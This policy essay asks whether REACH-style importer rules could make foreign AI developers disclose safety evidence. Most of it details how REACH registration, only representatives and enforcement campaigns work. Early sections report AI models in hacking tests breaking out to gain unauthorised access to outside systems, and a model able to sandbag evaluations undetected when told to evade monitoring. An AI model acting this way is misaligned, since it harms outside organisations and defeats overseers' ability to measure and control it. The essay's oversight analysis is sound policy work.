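# Can importer-side rules force foreign AI developers to disclose safety evidence?

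## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

The companies that train the most capable AI models are mostly American or Chinese, while the people who use those models live almost everywhere. A government elsewhere cannot send inspectors into an office in San Francisco or Hangzhou or order the staff there to hand over their test results. But it has authority over its own market, so it can require foreign companies to submit safety evidence before selling there. A company can then comply or stay out of that market.

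Such a condition is an importer-side rule, meaning one that makes market access depend on duties met by, or on behalf of, whoever brings a foreign product into the market. One example is REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), a European Union regulation in force since June 2007. It keeps a substance off the EU market in quantities of a tonne or more a year unless someone established in the EU has registered it with data on its hazards. A manufacturer in Ohio or Gujarat therefore has to get data to someone in Europe or lose its European customers. The question is whether the same kind of rule can obtain safety evidence from AI developers abroad. It has some urgency because in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, including those based outside the EU.

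### What developers know and outsiders don't

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Its safety evidence is its records of dangerous-capability tests, alignment tests, safeguard tests, security measures and incidents. Two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, published examples of all five between late July and early September 2026.

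Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it labels CB-1. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon, which would be the CB-2 level.

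Alignment tests measure whether a model stays within what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, the company's coding tool. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested Astra's safeguards against automated attackers and against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) from earlier rounds of testing. For security, OpenAI lists stricter isolation of the model during development and encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model in training.

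The incident report is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It describes three occasions when a Claude model undergoing a hacking test reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems.

The companies disclosed a fair amount, nearly all of it by choice. Anthropic ran most of the system card's evaluations in-house, and it also sets the thresholds. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's trigger for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. There may be good reasons for the change, but a reader who learns that a model falls short of the threshold is relying on the company for the test, the score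 and the threshold itself.

Independent reviewers can see more if the developer consents. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its reviewers read five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Other reviewers work from the published documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, assesses how transparent and verifiable the documentation is but does not test the models. Some models have no system card. Anthropic did not reveal until 14 August 2026 that it had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*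 (2026).

Even officials in a developer's own country cannot always get safety evidence from it. After the hacking incidents, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic for the logs and sent it a list of questions. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. One of these was how often in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. Anthropic had said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incidents, but Casar called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the logs stay private. Anthropic could decline because a legislator's letter is only a request. A regulator in another country is in an even weaker position, unless refusal has consequences for the company.

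### The burden of proof before and after REACH

European chemicals regulators had a version of this problem in the 1990s, with European producers as much as with foreign ones. The law then classed industrial chemicals that companies had declared to be on the market in September 1981 as "existing" substances, and all later ones as "new". Companies had to test a new substance before selling more than 10 kilograms of it, but existing substances were exempt from that requirement. The European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the White Paper that led to REACH, counted 100,106 existing substances and some 2,700 new ones, and estimated that existing substances made up more than 99% of total volume. Authorities had selected about 140 of the existing substances for a full risk assessment.

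Part of the trouble was that public authorities did the assessing, and they could demand further tests from a company only after proving that a substance might present a serious risk. The Commission observed that this was almost impossible to prove without test results, so a company that had never tested an old product was unlikely to be made to test it. The courts were little help, because injured people had to prove that the substance caused their injury, and they had no test results either. The Commission also thought the arrangement hindered innovation, because the burdens fell on whoever brought out something new, including safer substitutes.

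Before REACH, regulators bore the burden of proving chemicals safe, according to the legal scholar Katerina Stoykova's *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology* (2025). REACH, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), opens with recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, that place responsibility for managing risks on the companies that make, import, sell or use a substance. Manufacturers and importers are to generate data, with new tests if necessary, and send a dossier to a new European Chemicals Agency. Under Article 5, headed *No data, no market*, nobody may make a substance in the EU or place it on the market there until it is registered, if the law requires registration.

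"Burden of proof" covers two different burdens here, and the difference matters for AI. The first is the burden of producing information, which REACH put on industry for every substance that needs registration. The second is the burden of persuading an authority that the product is acceptable, which REACH shifted much less. It falls on companies that need an authorisation to use certain substances of very high concern. They must show that the risks are adequately controlled, or that the benefits justify the use and no suitable alternative exists. An ordinary substance may circulate once someone has registered it, and an authority that wants to restrict it must still base the restriction on an assessment of its risks. Taken literally, "no data, no market" requires a file to exist but leaves its quality to later checks.

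The rule affects foreign producers because it covers importers. Although the EU has no authority over a chemical plant in Texas, it can regulate the firm in Rotterdam that buys from the plant, and that firm cannot register a substance without data on it. *EU White Paper*, an early American issue paper preserved in the web archive of the University of North Texas Libraries, predicted a major impact on US chemical companies exporting to Europe, largely because of the testing and reporting. It also expected effects on exporters of finished goods such as toys and textiles. European producers were to face the same duties. The Commission's White Paper had ruled out discrimination against imported substances in light of World Trade Organization rules.

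### Four results that a disclosure rule can achieve

Whether a rule of this sort "works" depends on what one wanted from it. There are four results worth keeping apart:

- Someone answerable. The foreign firm names a person or company within reach of the authorities, to whom they can send questions and penalties. Anthropic, for instance, names Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider of its general-purpose models in the European Economic Area.
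- Existing evidence handed over. The firm gives the authorities records it already has, such as the logs that Casar asked for.
- New evidence produced. The firm runs a test or a review that it would not otherwise have run.
- Evidence that is true and sufficient. The results are accurate, and there is enough there to decide whether the product is acceptably safe.

A rule can easily achieve one of these and miss the next, as the hacking incidents show. By Anthropic's account, as Casar relays it, the earliest happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. The company started reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If a regulator had demanded all of Anthropic's incident reports in June, Anthropic would have answered honestly without mentioning the April incident, because it had the raw transcripts but had not yet reviewed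 them. Only a duty to review them would have uncovered the incident.

New evidence may also be inconclusive. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1, in a version without its usual refusals, could run an influence campaign, and the score fell within the range the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have hit its ceiling and the targets were simulated people. A regulator that received this new, candidly reported result still would not know how manipulative the model is. Evidence could also be inaccurate. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without detection. In principle, then, a developer could report in good faith a score that understates what its model can do. Chemical tests can also go wrong, but not because the substance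 deliberately changes the result.

These four results are the standard for judging every finding below, on chemicals and on AI. For example, a count of the foreign suppliers who registered under REACH is good evidence that someone became answerable and that files arrived, but it doesn't show how many of the files contained new tests or how many were correct.

### Earlier comparisons of chemicals and AI regulation

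Little has been written comparing chemicals registration with AI regulation. An early example is a February 2020 blog post by Leigh Dodds, a data specialist, titled *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* Dodds presents it as a thought experiment, not a well-researched proposal. Companies would register certain well-defined applications, such as facial recognition or autonomous vehicles, with standard documentation, and would test them by agreed protocols. Dodds seems most interested in a lesser-known part of REACH, which requires companies registering the same substance to share data and costs to avoid repeating animal tests. AI companies might likewise pool their training and test data. Dodds concedes that this suits only applications with similar data needs, of which there may be few. Dodds says little about foreign manufacturers.

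Four years later, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed national registers of frontier models because governments had to rely on whatever developers volunteered. It gives REACH one paragraph, in a list of precedents that also includes US registers of drugs, nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. The proposal is milder than REACH in one respect, because developers would mainly submit information they already have, including the results of any evaluations they happen to have run, and would not have to meet mandatory standards or run new tests. For enforcement, it proposes fines on developers and a requirement that businesses using a frontier model verify its registration. Applied to a foreign model, that requirement would put pressure on the supplier through its customers, much as REACH does.

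*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) borrows from REACH for a narrower purpose, to help interpret how the AI Act treats research and development. REACH distinguishes scientific research from research oriented towards products and processes. The paper suggests that, by analogy, work on scaling up AI capabilities or improving a training pipeline could count as product-oriented. This is relevant to models like the one Anthropic revealed in August, which a company may use internally for months before selling, if it ever sells them.

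Other writers have argued for the same shift in the burden of proof on different grounds. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws on Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* case, in which New Zealand challenged French testing at the International Court of Justice. Weeramantry reasoned that the party causing a threat of irreversible damage may hold most of the information about it, and so should carry the burden of proof. The paper applies this reasoning to AI developers and concludes that no one should authorise an AI product for the market until its potential adverse effects are fully understood. REACH registration never required anything close to full understanding, and probably no chemical could have met that standard.

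Drugs and medical devices are another common comparison. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, examines how well the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight would suit foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products build. It finds that these models may pose risks at least as great as those of the agency's highest-risk class of medical device. Under this kind of premarket approval, a regulator judges the evidence before the product goes on sale. Under REACH registration, the company files its data and may then sell, and the regulator checks the quality of the data afterwards, if at all. Registration is much easier to run for a government that has few AI experts, but it provides much less assurance.

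*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on American chemical and radiation regulation, shows what can happen when the maker holds the evidence, though it does not discuss REACH. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont found that low doses of PFAS, the "forever chemicals" of the title, seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and public science took decades to catch up. The essay acknowledges that the comparison with AI is imperfect, because the set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite, while AI models keep multiplying, and a minor adjustment can change how safe a model is. Test data on benzene still apply for as long as anyone sells it, but a developer can alter a model the week after filing its results, so those results may no longer describe the model in use.

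## How REACH makes a manufacturer outside the EU supply hazard data

A foreign supplier exporting to the EU "has no responsibilities under REACH", according to the European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance on registration* (2021). Its importers are responsible for registration, so a foreign manufacturer that withholds its hazard data breaks no law, though it may lose European customers.

### Who counts as the importer

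Article 6 of REACH places the duty to register on manufacturers and importers, and only people and companies established in the EU (which for this purpose includes Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) count as either. Import means physical introduction into the EU's customs territory, and the importer is whoever is responsible for it. This definition works for shipped chemicals but doesn't obviously apply to an AI model that Europeans use over the internet, so a rule for AI needs a different trigger.

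Even with drums of chemicals, it can be hard to tell who the importer is. ECHA gives the example of a company that orders eight tonnes of a substance from a distributor in another EU country. The distributor buys it from a foreign manufacturer, which ships directly to the first company to save on transport. The first company's name is on the customs papers, but ECHA treats the distributor as the importer because the distributor chose to buy from outside the EU. A sales agent who only passes on orders, without owning the goods or taking responsibility for them, is not an importer.

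The importer must complete its registration before bringing in the goods, which requires knowing what they contain. For a mixture such as paint or ink, the importer registers each substance that reaches a tonne a year, not the mixture itself. It therefore needs to know the ingredients and their concentrations, which the manufacturer may regard as a trade secret.

REACH's registration requirement does not cover polymers, the class of material that includes plastics, or substances used in medicines or food. The one-tonne threshold also applies to each importer separately, so a manufacturer could sell nine tonnes of a substance a year through ten importers taking 900 kilograms each, and none of them would have to register it if they had no other source.

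### The only representative

Article 8 lets the foreign manufacturer take charge of registration by appointing an "only representative", a person or company in the EU that takes over the importers' registration duties for its product. The law then treats the importers as "downstream users", its term for businesses that use a substance without making or importing it, so they don't have to register.

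According to ECHA, a foreign company can appoint a representative only if it makes the substance, blends the mixture or produces the article itself, so a trader who only resells chemicals cannot appoint one. The company may have only one representative per substance. The representative needs an official address in the EU where the authorities can reach it, and enough practical background in chemicals to do the job. It must keep an up-to-date list of the importers it covers and the tonnage each one takes. According to *Only Representatives (ORs)*, a guide from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, the appointment must be in writing and the importers must have confirmation that it covers their tonnage.

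The representative is fully liable for the importers' obligations, so of the four results, the appointment produces someone answerable. But the representative may have no influence over the factory and depends on a client abroad for nearly all the information in the file.

Appointing an only representative is voluntary, so the manufacturer has to see some advantage in it. *Only Representatives*, from the Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, describes the appointment as a way to relieve importing customers of their registration duties. An importer choosing between two similar products will probably prefer the one that spares it from compiling a dossier, paying a fee and keeping the file up to date for years. ECHA also suggests an only representative where revealing a mixture's composition to importers could have consequences for the manufacturer. The manufacturer can then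 give the full recipe to the representative without showing it to customers, who might copy it or buy the ingredients separately. Having a representative also makes it easier to change distributors. An importer's registration belongs to the importer, so a new distributor would need its own, whereas a representative can add the new distributor to its list.

Importers must still be able to show inspectors which of their purchases the representative has registered. If an importer buys five tonnes of a substance from a manufacturer with a representative and three tonnes from one without, it must register the three tonnes itself.

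A large foreign company can instead have an EU subsidiary import and register the goods. This also keeps the recipe within the group, but independent customers who import directly from the parent company would still have to register.

### How the requirements rise with tonnage

The amount of data required depends mainly on how much of the substance the registrant makes or imports in a calendar year. Annexes VII to X of the regulation list the standard requirements for four tonnage bands. Each annex adds to the ones before it, so a registrant at 1,000 tonnes has to meet all four. The table leaves out some minor tests, and many of the others have conditions.

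| Tonnes a year | Annex | Main requirements added at this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to under 10 | VII | Physical properties such as melting point, solubility and flammability; skin and eye irritation; skin allergy; gene mutation in bacteria; acute toxicity by mouth; short-term toxicity to water fleas; effect on algae; biodegradability |
| 10 to under 100 | VIII | Genetic damage in mammalian cells; acute toxicity by a second route; a 28-day repeated-dose study; a screening test for effects on reproduction; short-term toxicity to fish |
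| 100 to under 1,000 | IX | A 90-day repeated-dose study; effects on the unborn young of one species; long-term toxicity to water fleas and fish; breakdown in water, soil and sediment; accumulation in fish; effects on soil organisms |
| 1,000 or more | X | A more extensive study of reproduction across generations; effects on the unborn young of a second species; long-term toxicity to soil and sediment organisms; in some cases, a cancer study |

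At 10 tonnes or more, the registrant must also write a chemical safety report that assesses the substance's hazards. If the substance is hazardous, the report must include an estimate of how much workers, consumers and the environment are exposed to it, and an assessment of whether the risks are under control.

Some older substances in the lowest band, 1 to 10 tonnes, require only data on physical properties. To qualify, a substance must show no sign of causing cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or of persisting and building up in the environment. If its uses would spread it widely, it must also show no sign of other hazards. This test is a little circular, because a substance that nobody has tested will show few signs of any hazard.

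Tonnage is a rough stand-in for exposure that an inspector can check against invoices and customs records. It is a poor measure of how dangerous a substance is. A highly toxic chemical sold at five tonnes a year needs fewer standard tests than a mild one sold at 5,000.

### Getting permission for the larger studies

Companies may run missing Annex VII and VIII tests without prior approval. For a missing test under Annex IX or X, the registrant must first send ECHA a testing proposal and wait for a decision. The main purpose is to prevent unnecessary animal experiments. The registrant must document the alternatives it considered. If a proposal involves vertebrate animals, ECHA publishes it and invites others to submit relevant data.

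The registrant submits the proposal in its registration dossier in place of the result. A substance can therefore be on the market, at hundreds or thousands of tonnes a year, while the 90-day study is still awaiting approval or under way. The REACH slogan "no data, no market" is not quite accurate for the larger studies, because a plan to produce the data is enough to begin with. The advantage is that the authority sees the plan before the company pays for the study and uses animals in it. An AI developer that chooses its own methods and thresholds for testing its model goes through no similar review.

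### Standard methods, and ways to avoid testing

Under Article 13, a registrant must test toxicity using methods laid down in a separate EU regulation, or other international methods that the Commission or ECHA recognises. Tests of toxicity to people or wildlife must also comply with Good Laboratory Practice, a quality system for how a laboratory plans, performs, monitors, records, archives and reports a study. This lets an inspector trace a published figure back to the original measurements, though it doesn't guarantee that the study's conclusion is correct.

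Under a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and some other countries that have joined, must accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed the OECD's methods and principles. A manufacturer in Ohio can therefore commission a study from a laboratory in Ohio and use it in a European registration without the EU having to repeat it.

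Registrants can also leave out a standard test if they justify this under the rules in the annexes. One common substitute is read-across, which uses data on one substance to predict the properties of a similar one. If two solvents differ by a single carbon atom and the body breaks them down in the same way, a registrant might argue that a study of one covers both. Other substitutes include computer models that estimate toxicity from chemical structure, tests on cells instead of animals, and "weight of evidence", which combines several sources that would be too weak alone. A registrant may also argue that the test is unnecessary because nobody comes into contact with the substance.

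The law encourages much of this, since Article 25 allows tests on vertebrate animals only as a last resort. But it relies heavily on the registrant's scientific argument, and the registrant saves money if the argument succeeds. ECHA often found problems with read-across arguments in particular when it examined the dossiers.

### Sharing data and costs

Before testing anything, a company that wants to register a substance asks ECHA whether anyone has already registered it. If so, the company has to join the existing registrants in a joint submission. One member, the lead registrant, files the hazard data required for the highest tonnage band in the group. The others file shorter dossiers giving their own identity and the composition and uses of their product. An only representative takes part on the same terms and joins separately for each manufacturer it represents.

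The newcomer pays for its share of the data. It must not repeat a vertebrate test that another registrant has already done, and it can also ask for studies that didn't involve vertebrates. The two sides must make every effort to agree on a price that is fair, transparent and non-discriminatory. The newcomer usually buys a letter of access, which lets it rely on the joint data in its own registration. If the talks fail, it can take the dispute to ECHA, which looks at how hard each side tried to agree and may let the newcomer refer to the data anyway.

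Registrants of the same substance are often competitors, so the European Union barred them from using these talks to exchange information about production capacity, sales volumes or market shares. It also limited how long data owners keep their advantage, by letting other manufacturers and importers use a study summary for their own registrations once it has been in a registration for 12 years.

A company can opt out of some or all of the joint data on one of three grounds: disproportionate cost, the risk of revealing commercially sensitive information, or disagreement with the lead registrant's choice of studies. It has to explain why in the dossier and loses the discount on its fee. ECHA may also pick its registration for an early compliance check.

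Because registrants share data, the foreign manufacturer may not supply much hazard data itself. REACH collects data about a substance from whoever has it. If European companies registered a solvent years ago, a firm in Gujarat that makes it may need to give its representative little more than the composition, the uses and the money for a letter of access. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) lists 32,515 completed registrations covering 10,708 substances, or about three per substance, for the last big deadline, which fell in 2018 and applied to substances between 1 and 100 tonnes a year.

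That was the end of a ten-year period for phasing in existing chemicals, during which companies made nearly 90,000 registrations, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over*. They added about 18,911 more between 2021 and 2025, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026). That brings the total to over 100,000, although fewer are probably still active because companies drop products or close.

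Companies can share hazard data under REACH because the same solvent made in two places is the same substance, apart from impurities, so a rat study of one applies to the other. Frontier AI models from different developers are different products even if they perform alike, so a regulator that wants evidence about one of them has to get it from that model's developer or test the model.

### What the public can see

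Registrants mostly file summaries of their studies rather than the full reports. The more detailed summaries, called robust study summaries, should contain enough about the methods and results for a specialist to judge the study independently. ECHA then publishes much of the dossier on its website, under rules that divide the information into three groups.

The first group is public even if the registrant objects. It includes the result of each study of toxicity to people or wildlife, the substance's hazard classification, the exposure levels below which the registrant expects no harm, and the guidance on safe use. The second group is public unless the registrant asks for confidentiality and ECHA accepts its reasons. It includes the study summaries, the tonnage band, trade names and certain impurities. The third group normally stays secret because the law presumes that disclosure would damage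 the company. It consists of the full composition of a mixture, the precise use of a substance, the exact tonnage, and the links between a manufacturer or importer and its customers. ECHA can still disclose this information if urgent action is essential to protect health, safety or the environment.

Under REACH, a company can keep its recipe and customer list private, but not the finding that its product damages the liver. AI developers will also object that disclosing safety evidence would reveal trade secrets, and regulators could respond by making the same distinction.

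### Submission and fees

ECHA's software first checks the dossier for viruses and formatting errors. Software and staff then carry out the completeness check, which establishes only that the required information is there. ECHA reports the outcome within three weeks. If something is missing, the registrant has one chance to supply it, generally within four months. After a second failure, ECHA rejects the dossier and keeps the fee. If the dossier is complete, ECHA issues a registration number and imports can begin.

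Since November 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2067* has set the standard fee for a company in a joint submission at €1,558 for 1 to 10 tonnes, €4,190 for 10 to 100, €11,204 for 100 to 1,000 and €30,202 above that. Individual submissions cost about a third more. Asking ECHA to withhold information costs extra. A member of a joint submission pays, for example, €4,384 for a study summary and €1,461 for the tonnage band.

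Smaller companies pay less. In the 100 to 1,000 tonne band, the joint fee falls to €469 for a micro-enterprise, the smallest size class. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 340/2008* (2008) bases the fee on the size of the foreign manufacturer, not its representative, so a multinational cannot claim the discount by appointing a one-person consultancy to represent it.

The fee is often the smaller part of the total cost. A single long animal study typically costs far more than any of these fees. The registrants negotiate the price of a letter of access themselves, and it depends on how many studies the group had to commission and how many companies are sharing the cost. The manufacturer or importer may also have to pay the representative and hire consultants to write the dossier.

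### An example: 120 tonnes through three importers

Suppose a manufacturer outside the EU ships 120 tonnes of a substance to the EU each year. Three independent importers take 60, 40 and 20 tonnes, and none of them buys the substance from anyone else. No exemption applies, and all the companies are too large for a fee discount.

| | Each importer registers | One only representative registers |
| --- | --- | --- |
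| Tonnage that counts | 60, 40 and 20 | 120 |
| Band | 10 to 100 tonnes for each | 100 to 1,000 tonnes |
| Standard data | Annexes VII and VIII | Annexes VII, VIII and IX |
| Chemical safety report | Yes | Yes |
| Testing proposals | None needed | One for each missing Annex IX study |
| ECHA fees, joint submission | 3 × €4,190 = €12,570 | €11,204 |
| Who needs the full composition | All three importers | The representative |

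The same 120 tonnes go to the same places in both columns, but the data requirements differ. ECHA bases an only representative's requirements on the total tonnage it covers for a manufacturer, so at 120 tonnes it needs the 90-day study, the study of unborn young and the long-term tests on fish. Three importers registering separately stay below 100 tonnes each and need none of these. When a manufacturer appoints an only representative to protect its recipe and please its customers, the result is therefore more safety data, a slightly lower ECHA fee and possibly a much larger laboratory bill.

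If the 20-tonne importer dropped out, the representative would still have exactly 100 tonnes, enough for the higher band. If the 60-tonne importer were registering for itself and bought another 40 tonnes from a second foreign supplier that had no representative, it would also reach 100 tonnes and need the Annex IX data, because an importer's registration covers all its foreign sources.

A manufacturer can't get below the threshold by dividing the 120 tonnes between two representatives, because it is limited to one per substance. But ECHA counts each company in a corporate group as a separate manufacturer, so if two sister companies made 60 tonnes each, their representatives would file two registrations in the lower band. A manufacturer may also be able to have its representative cover only the 60 and 20 tonne importers and leave the third to register alone. ECHA ties the tonnage to what the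 contract between manufacturer and representative covers, which seems to allow this.

The amount of new testing depends on who else has registered the substance. If another company has already registered it at 100 tonnes or more, the joint dossier should contain the Annex IX studies, or proposals for them, and the representative would mainly need a more expensive letter of access than the importers. If these companies are the only registrants, the choice between the two columns may determine whether anyone does the studies.

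A manufacturer may already have done a 90-day study and not liked the result. Registrants must gather all the available information on a substance, whatever the tonnage. But the three importers can file only what they can get hold of, and the manufacturer has no duty under REACH to tell them that the study exists. An only representative should ask the manufacturer for as much information as possible, but it can't force the manufacturer to answer either. If the representative's tonnage band requires a 90-day study, the manufacturer has to hand over the one it has, pay for another or find an acceptable substitute. REACH is therefore fairly good at obtaining the studies it lists for a given tonnage, but much weaker when a company keeps quiet about something not on the list, as DuPont did with its early findings on PFAS.

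## How many foreign suppliers registered: inspections and customs checks

No list exists of all the foreign chemicals that need an EU registration, so the exact share of foreign suppliers that complied is unknown. ECHA's database shows only the companies that did register. In June 2015 it held 10,620 registrants, about 30% of them "only representatives", according to ECHA's *Forum REACH-EN-FORCE 3* (2015). Inspectors have to find the companies that should have registered but didn't.

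National authorities employ those inspectors and coordinate their work through a network called the Enforcement Forum. Occasionally the Forum picks one part of the law, and inspectors across Europe check compliance with it using a common questionnaire. Two of these campaigns, REF-3 in 2013 and 2014 and REF-12 in 2024, concentrated on imports. Inspectors in these two campaigns could not count manufacturers that had refused to supply data and stopped exporting to Europe, because there were no shipments to inspect.

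### REF-3: 1,169 companies

REF-3 covered 1,169 companies and 5,746 substances in 28 countries. About 86% of the substances were imports. Inspectors mostly found the companies through customs, by asking for import declarations filed under certain tariff codes, the numbers that classify traded goods. In 71% of countries the records covered at least a year, so inspectors could add up a company's shipments and see whether it had imported a tonne or more. They then checked whether the company had a registration or a valid reason for not having one.

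Many of these leads took inspectors to companies with no duty to register. In some countries this happened in up to 80% of inspections, often because an only representative had taken over the duty. The representatives were hard to find because they neither send nor receive the goods and customs records rarely lead to them. They made up only 17% of the companies inspected in 2014.

Inspectors found that 151 companies, or 13%, had broken the registration rules for at least one substance. The rate was 6% for manufacturers in the EU, 15% for importers and 34% for only representatives. It was also higher among the smallest firms (18%) than among large ones (8%). Most of the 151 companies (107) lacked a registration they needed, but only 29, about 2% of all those inspected, had registered none of the substances they should have. ECHA considered 13% very high for a law that had been in force for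 years, though it saw no sign that any one industry was systematically evading the law.

Complying was also easier then than it is now. Companies dealing in older substances at low tonnages had until 2018 to register if they had pre-registered, which meant telling ECHA about the substance without supplying hazard data. A company could therefore pass the inspection before producing any safety evidence. About 27% of the inspected companies had only pre-registered.

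### Checking both the importer and its representative

When an importer says that an only representative covers its purchases, the inspector needs to confirm this with the representative, which may be in another country. In 2014 inspectors carried out about 630 investigations at importers of this kind and followed 104 through to the representative. Anwander (2016) describes the steps in *ORs*, a presentation to the Forum. An inspector visits the importer and collects the representative's details. An inspector in the representative's country then checks whether it is the right company and whether its information about the importer is correct. The answer goes back to the first inspector, who takes action against the importer if necessary.

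Inspectors found at least one breach at 33 of the 104 representatives (32%). Less detailed checks had found breaches at only 16, so following the chain roughly doubled the number.

The most common problem, at 23% of the inconsistencies, was that the company in question was not the representative. In 21% the representative did not know the importer, and in 10% the representative did not exist. Some representatives lacked enough practical background in handling the substance (8%) or up-to-date tonnage records (6%). Only 5% of the inconsistencies involved a failure to register or pre-register the substance.

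A genuine representative had usually handled the registration, but often could not say whose imports it covered. ECHA warned that in up to 32% of these cases the importer could also be in breach, perhaps without knowing it. A representative that doesn't know its importers also can't add up their tonnages, so it may register in too low a tonnage band.

In one case Anwander describes, the manufacturer confirmed by email that it had appointed "an OR" (only representative) but didn't say who. The importer imported more than a tonne a year, had no registration to show and didn't know whom to ask. The manufacturer may not have broken any rule, since REACH requires it to tell importers about the appointment but doesn't clearly require it to name the representative. In 2016 the Forum agreed to build a database of "ghost" representatives that existed only as a post office box.

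ECHA recommended changing the law to exempt importers only if they held written confirmation of their tonnages from the representative. It also wanted representatives to list their importers in the registration file, and it recommended a single EU database of import declarations because each country kept its own and inspectors struggled to total a representative's imports across borders.

A later campaign, REF-7, covered 49 representatives in 2019. According to ECHA's *REF-7 project report on registration duties* (2020), 40 of them met their obligations, four did not, and the evidence on the other five was inconclusive. This is a better result than in 2014, but from a small sample. REF-7 also recorded 292 substances for which a representative had taken over the registration. In 47 of these cases, the manufacturer's notice proving this was missing.

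### REF-12: imports in 2024

ECHA's *Forum REF-12 project report* (2025) covers 2,603 controls in 29 countries. Many were searches for restricted substances in products such as jewellery and toys, but 1,211 concerned registration. In 408 of those, the substance did not need registering, for instance because the company imported less than a tonne a year. Of the remaining 803 substances, importers had registered 300 and foreign suppliers' only representatives had registered 357. The other 146, or 18%, were in breach, nearly always because there was no registration.

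According to the report, its results do not necessarily represent the EU market. Countries chose their own targets, and some carried out far more inspections than others. The Forum's chair said in ECHA's podcast about the project that inspectors had picked shipments where they expected to find breaches. The breach rate for imports as a whole is therefore probably below 18%, but REF-12 doesn't show how far below.

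The podcast also compares REF-12 with the earlier campaigns. The share of missing registrations seems to have risen steeply, but the campaigns counted different things.

| | REF-3 | REF-7 | REF-12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year of inspections | 2013–2014 | 2019 | 2024 |
| Focus | Mostly imports | EU production and imports | Imports only |
| Substances in the calculation | All 5,746 inspected, including exempt ones | 1,193 that needed registration | 803 that needed registration |
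| Registration missing | 167 (3%) | 77 (6.5%) | 146 (18%) |

REF-7 covered many manufacturers in the EU, nearly all of which complied. Inspectors found a breach of the basic duty to register in 2 of 495 inspections of manufacturers, compared with 65 of 468 inspections of importers. If ECHA had reported on importers alone, its figure would have been much closer to REF-12's.

REF-3 already concentrated on imports, so its low figure must have another cause. One is that the calculation included substances that did not need a registration, or did not need one yet. In 2014 inspectors recorded more detail on the status of 627 substances, one per company. Of these, 43 lacked a required registration, while about 360 were registered by the company or covered by an only representative. Counting only these two groups, 11% lacked a registration. That rate is too high, because inspectors were told to report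 the most serious breach they found at each company. The real figure for 2014 was probably between 3% and 11%. Compliance may have worsened since then, but the three headline figures are poor evidence of it.

Results in REF-12 also differed by country of origin. Registration was missing for 48% of the substances from Türkiye, 28% from the UK, 19% from India, 16% from China and 7% from the United States. Each figure except China's is based on fewer than 100 substances. ECHA suggests that Brexit may explain the UK figure, because UK registrations became invalid and companies had to repeat them or transfer them to someone in the EU. If that is right, hazard data probably already existed for many of these substances, but no one in the EU was answerable for them.

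### Stopping goods and punishing importers

Customs officers can stop goods at the border, but in most countries they rely on REACH inspectors to tell them whether the goods comply. If customs have reasonable cause to suspect a breach, they hold the goods and notify the inspectors' authority. Unless the authority asks customs within four working days to keep holding the goods, they go through. If the authority concludes that the goods break the law, customs refuse to release them and may have them destroyed or sent back.

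When REF-12 checks took place before release, customs kept out 88% of the non-compliant goods and let in another 8% after the importer took corrective measures. These percentages cover every kind of breach, and much of what customs stopped was jewellery containing nickel, cadmium or lead.

Inspectors seldom caught unregistered substances before customs released them. In 80% of the registration checks, they worked from records of past imports, which did not affect customs clearance. ECHA's success rates for each method imply that checks before release found only about ten of the 146 breaches. An officer with a scanner can quickly find nickel in a bracelet, but scanning a drum won't show whether anyone has registered its contents or whether the importer has passed one tonne for the year.

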